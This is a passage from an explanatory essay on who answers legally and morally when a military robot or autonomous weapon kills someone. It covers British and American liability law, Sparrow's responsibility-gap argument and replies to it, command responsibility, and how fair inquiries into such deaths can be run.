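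Lord Mance, who dissented, doubted that courts could keep equipment and command decisions apart. The papers in the tank case alleged that an officer had learned where the other tanks were about 12 hours before the shooting and told nobody. The ministry could argue that this officer's silence, not missing equipment, caused the death. Similarly, a ministry sued for supplying too few robots could answer that the captain had one and left it behind. The captain would not have to pay damages, but might have to watch the ministry's lawyers argue that the death was the captain's fault.

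### Why an American family usually cannot sue

American courts would almost certainly reject the family's claim without asking whether anyone had been careless. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court decided three cases together. One soldier had died in a barracks fire blamed on a faulty heating system, and another had died after treatment by army surgeons. The third had survived an army operation, but a surgeon later removed a towel marked "Medical Department U.S. Army" from his stomach. The Court rejected all three claims. Under the resulting Feres doctrine, the government is not liable for injuries to service members that arise from "activity incident to service".

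The court reasoned that no private employer has powers comparable to an army's, and that soldiers and their families already had a compensation scheme. One of the widows stood to receive more than $22,000 in benefits, compared with the $15,000 maximum she could have won under Illinois law. Families don't have to prove fault to be paid under the scheme, which helps them but also means that nobody has to explain the decision in court.

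In November 2025 the justices declined to reconsider the doctrine, but Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, called it "a difficult decision to justify". She asked Congress to end it, while Justice Clarence Thomas would have overruled it, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief against the doctrine. Congress already allows claims for malpractice in military hospitals, and Kime (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault*, reports a proposal for a similar exception.

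Even if the doctrine were abolished, the family of a soldier killed on a supply run abroad could not sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which separately excludes claims arising from combat activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. Those exclusions would also stop the farmer's family from suing the American government under the act.

A contractor is easier to sue. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan, could sue Fluor, a company responsible for supervising the bomber. The army had required Fluor to hire Afghans but, according to Hencely, had not required it to leave the bomber unsupervised. Fritze (2026), in *Supreme Court allows soldier injured in Bagram suicide bombing to sue contractor*, contrasts the case with a 1988 ruling that protected a helicopter manufacturer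 because the military had approved the design.

A robot's maker might therefore escape liability if the army had approved the feature that caused the death, such as stopping in the open when the radio link fails. The maker would be in a weaker position if the software did something the army had never approved, as would a repair company that skipped checks required by its contract. Even then, the family would have to win under state law, and Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have 'immunity' to lawsuits brought by troops* notes that some states may make such claims easier than others.

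### Whether lawsuits push commanders towards machines

The British ruling gives the ministry a reason to buy useful robots, issue them promptly and train people to operate them, but it gives the captain much less reason to send one. Critics feared that the courts would interfere far more. *The judicialisation of war?* (Scorer, 2013) reports one observer's worry that soldiers might seek injunctions. The judges tried to prevent that by insisting that the armed forces should not have to conduct operations under the threat of litigation.

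The ruling could even discourage a ministry from buying robots. Courts may treat a decision never to buy them as political, but a decision to buy them and then train the operators badly is easier to challenge. A ministry concerned only with lawsuits might prefer to have no robots at all. (It would presumably also care about losing soldiers.)

Military discipline has not pushed commanders hard towards using machines either. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Pyle (2019), a US Navy lawyer, writes in *The Culture of Command* that an automated weapon on the ship might have stopped the attack. The captain had not activated it because he expected no threat from that direction. The Navy did not court-martial him. Pyle thinks it could have charged him with neglecting his duty by not using the technology he had, and that doing so would have encouraged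 other captains to rely on their machines.

That would have been a good lesson for some machines but not for others. A year later the crew of another American warship, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian passenger plane, even though the ship's automated systems had correctly assessed it as civilian. More trust in the machine might have saved the passengers, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their machines too much.

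### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

If a remote-controlled robot kills the farmer, investigators can ask its operator what was on the screen and why that justified firing, but an autonomous weapon has no operator to question. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. In his example, quoted by Simpson and Müller, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender.

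The argument goes like this:

1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone responsible for unjust killings.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to learn and adapt, and so could neither predict nor control what it did.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose the target, much as a disobedient soldier might.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
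5. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

Sparrow thinks the life of a machine that could suffer would probably matter morally, so building such a machine to avoid the fourth step would leave no moral gain in sending it into danger instead of a soldier.

Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon sophisticated enough that its decisions are no longer really the commander's, but not enough to be blamed for them itself. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts for reasons but is not fully responsible.

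### Who answers for sending the weapon

Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and armed them. The children's limited responsibility doesn't excuse Kony. He is responsible for the killings because he gave weapons to people not competent to use them and led them into situations where unjust killings were likely. Similarly, an adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is to blame if the learner crashes.

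This reply is convincing when a commander sends a weapon that nobody has tested, or sends it somewhere it was never meant to be used, because the commander chose to let an incompetent machine select the victim. It is less convincing when the weapon has passed thousands of realistic trials, senior officials have approved it and the commander uses it exactly as intended. The weapon may still kill the farmer, but sending it is then not much like giving a gun to a child.

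For cases like that, Simpson and Müller divide responsibility as people already do for a bridge. Public officials set the standard, engineers build to it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a seven-tonne truck brings down a bridge with a five-tonne limit, the driver is to blame. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody may have done anything wrong, because a stronger bridge would have cost more than it was worth.

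On this view, officials are responsible for deciding how reliable the armed robot must be, engineers for making it that reliable, and the commander for using it only where and how the approval allows. Suppose officials decide, after comparing the robot with human soldiers, that it may attack at most one civilian for every 100 fighters. If the robot meets that standard and is as safe as technology allows, Simpson and Müller think some of the resulting deaths would be tragic, but nobody would deserve blame for them.

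People can owe something for a harm even if they are not to blame for it. They give the example of a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a small proportion of patients. The company may be justified in selling the drug and still owe compensation to the people it harms. An army could likewise owe the farmer's family an explanation and money even if nobody deserved punishment.

Sparrow could answer that this accepts his point, since it leaves some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. That is true, but well-trained soldiers who make reasonable mistakes also cause such deaths. A rule that someone must be to blame for every innocent death in war would rule out nearly all fighting, with or without robots. His argument is stronger against an army that uses the machine to avoid finding out whether anyone was at fault.

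### Why a single death reveals little about reliability

Setting a standard in advance helps only if investigators can tell whether the robot met it. Suppose officials allow an error rate of one civilian in every 100 people attacked, and the robot attacks 50 people, two of whom turn out to be civilians. A robot that met the standard would do at least this badly about 9% of the time, so the result is worrying but not proof of a fault. If three were civilians, the probability would fall to about 1.4%, and investigators would have good reason to suspect the robot or the way the army used it.

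The US directive on autonomous weapons sets no such error rate, so engineers can't be said to have missed it and captains can't know what risk the army has accepted. Simpson and Müller would blame public authorities for failing to regulate the weapon, which seems right. Officials who approve a machine without deciding how often it may kill the wrong person should not later leave the captain to explain why a particular death was unacceptable.

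The captain is still the easiest person to blame. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, warns about the "moral crumple zone", in which people absorb the blame for outcomes they did not really control, as part of a car is designed to absorb a crash. It also insists that a commander remains accountable however automated a system is. These positions are compatible only if the commander has real control, including enough information to question the machine and a way to stop it. The article gives the example of Australian artillery crews, who let a computer calculate firing data but check the results independently against maps before they fire.

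### Command responsibility

It is tempting to deal with autonomous weapons by applying command responsibility, the rule that can make commanders criminally liable for war crimes committed by their subordinates. It generally requires three things:

- The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
- The commander knew about the crime or, under many versions of the rule, should have known.
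- The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or punish those responsible.

The best-known case is General Tomoyuki Yamashita's. He commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War, and according to Pyle, troops under his command killed an estimated 35,000 civilians. An American military commission sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority, saying that a commander had a duty to take whatever measures were within his power to protect civilians and prisoners.

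Courts have disagreed about how much a commander must know. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, covers commanders who, in the circumstances, "should have known" about crimes. The American court-martial of the company commander at My Lai applied a stricter test, which required actual knowledge, and did not convict him. In an earlier case, a driver's negligence killed six soldiers. An American military court overturned the conviction of the senior soldier riding as a passenger, because that soldier had not known that the driver was being criminally negligent.

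Command responsibility fits a malfunction badly because it starts with a crime by a subordinate, and a robot has no intentions and so cannot commit one. A commander may have no way of knowing that an unusual shadow will make the software mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle. If the robot then kills the farmer, the commander can switch it off but cannot punish it. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, adds that command responsibility governs relationships of authority and obedience between people, and a machine is not part of such a relationship.

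The rule is a more useful analogy once the commander has been warned. If the robot shot at surrendering soldiers on Monday and the captain read the report, sending the robot out unchanged on Tuesday would be much harder to excuse. But a prosecutor would not need to treat the robot as a subordinate, because the captain could be held directly responsible for choosing to use a weapon known to be dangerous in that way.

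Pyle finds other grounds in American military law for prosecuting commanders. A commander who deliberately uses a machine to kill civilians is as responsible as if the weapon were a rifle. A commander who never learns what the machine can and cannot do may be guilty of dereliction of duty. Military law can also punish a killing caused by simple negligence, a lower standard than civilian courts usually require for homicide. A prosecutor would still have to show what a careful commander would have done differently, because a machine's mistake does not prove that the commander was careless.

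### The US Navy's stricter standard

The US Navy can hold commanders accountable without proving that they committed a crime. Its regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute", even when the officer has delegated a decision.

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain was asleep, and the officer in charge on the bridge had misjudged the situation and did not call him, though the Navy's procedures required it. The Navy nevertheless removed the captain from command and brought criminal charges against him, which it later dropped for reasons unrelated to their substance. It also removed commanders at three higher levels.

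Pyle argues that the Navy should apply the same standard if software steers the ship. A captain must answer for a bridge officer who breaks the rules, so it would be odd to excuse one who relied on a machine that at least follows its programming. This argument overstates how predictable machines are. A captain can question a young officer, notice that the officer is tired and arrange more training, but may not know which unusual ships the software will fail to recognise.

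The Navy's practice is still useful in one respect, because it lets superiors remove a captain whose judgement they no longer trust without claiming that the captain is a criminal. They can also ask for a full account and conclude that the captain did nothing wrong.

But a standard based on results can punish bad luck. Suppose 100 captains each make the same sensible decision to send a robot with a 1% chance of killing a civilian. On average, one of those robots will kill someone. If the Navy removes the captain who sent it, the other 99 may decide to send soldiers next time. The effect would be worse if the Navy kept captains whose soldiers died when a better machine was available.

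Pyle recognises part of this problem, and thinks a commander may deserve less blame if superiors ordered the machine's use against the commander's advice, and none for foreseeable errors within the risk that society accepted beforehand. These exceptions are sensible, but they mean the commander's responsibility is not absolute.

### What a fair inquiry needs

An inquiry should judge the decision by what the commander knew when making it, and should collect similar evidence whether the commander sent soldiers or a machine.

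| What investigators need to establish | If soldiers went | If the machine went |
|---|---|---|
| What the commander knew | Threats on the route and earlier casualties there | Test results, known faults and limits on its approved use |
| What else was possible | Whether a robot was working and available | Whether soldiers, another machine or waiting would have been better |
| What happened | Radio recordings and survivors' accounts | Video, operator commands, software version and operating mode |
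| Who pressed for what | Orders or rules that discouraged using the robot | Orders to use it, usage targets and warnings from testers |

The UK Supreme Court thought the Land Rover claims would similarly depend on who made decisions, where and when they made them, and what choices the rules left open at each level. Commanders' freedom matters because a captain deserves less of the blame when superiors have already made most of the decision.

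An inquiry can limit hindsight bias by giving some investigators only the evidence available before the decision and asking what they would have done. It should also look at similar decisions that ended well. If nine other captains sent the same robot into the same kind of street with the same information, the captain under investigation was probably not uniquely reckless, and all ten may have been following a bad policy.

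Suppose the captain in the earlier example had loaded the wounded soldier onto the partly tested evacuation robot without waiting any longer for brigade's permission, and the soldier had died when the robot broke down. An inquiry would find that the captain broke a rule. It should also find that the alternative was to risk two stretcher-bearers, and that brigade had not answered in time. Brigade would then have to explain its silence. If the captain had instead sent the stretcher-bearers and one had died, the inquiry should ask brigade why it required 14 test runs on such a dangerous route.

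The body running an inquiry should not have too much at stake in the result. A ministry being sued over equipment would benefit from blaming the captain, and a headquarters that had promoted the robot would benefit from blaming its operator. A manufacturer may control the records needed to find a software fault, so investigators need access to the original logs, and someone independent should be able to check them. The failure-reporting programme proposed in the House defence bill could also help investigators find similar accidents.

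### Following one authority and answering to another

Suppose the colonel ordered the captain to send the armed robot, which was approved for that kind of place. The order was lawful, and the captain knew of no fault in the robot. If the robot then kills the farmer, the host country may fairly demand an explanation and stop further operations. It would be unfair to punish the captain for failing to foresee a risk that the colonel, the testers and the senior officials had all accepted, so investigators should start with them.

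The captain's position is worse if the captain knew that the robot had mistaken two other farmers for fighters the previous week, even though the captain was under orders. The captain should then have told the colonel about those mistakes and, if the danger to civilians made the attack clearly unlawful, refused the order.

It would also be fair to discipline a captain whose only reason for breaking a binding safety rule was the colonel's enthusiasm for using more robots. The colonel should not escape blame just by pointing out that there was no order and the captain was free to refuse. Emails, usage figures and testimony from other captains may show whether the captain could really have refused.

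When a captain obeys a binding rule against using a robot and a soldier sent on foot dies, the colonel may be angry about the delay or the death, but cannot fairly punish the captain for following a rule that only a higher headquarters could waive. The headquarters that made the rule should explain why it was worth the risk to soldiers.

Sometimes two authorities give binding instructions that no one could follow together. Punishing the captain for disobeying either one would be unfair, provided the captain reported the conflict if there was time and did not attack unlawfully. The authorities may need months to decide which of them should have given way, but the army can compensate the farmer's family before then, because what it owes them does not depend on their decision.
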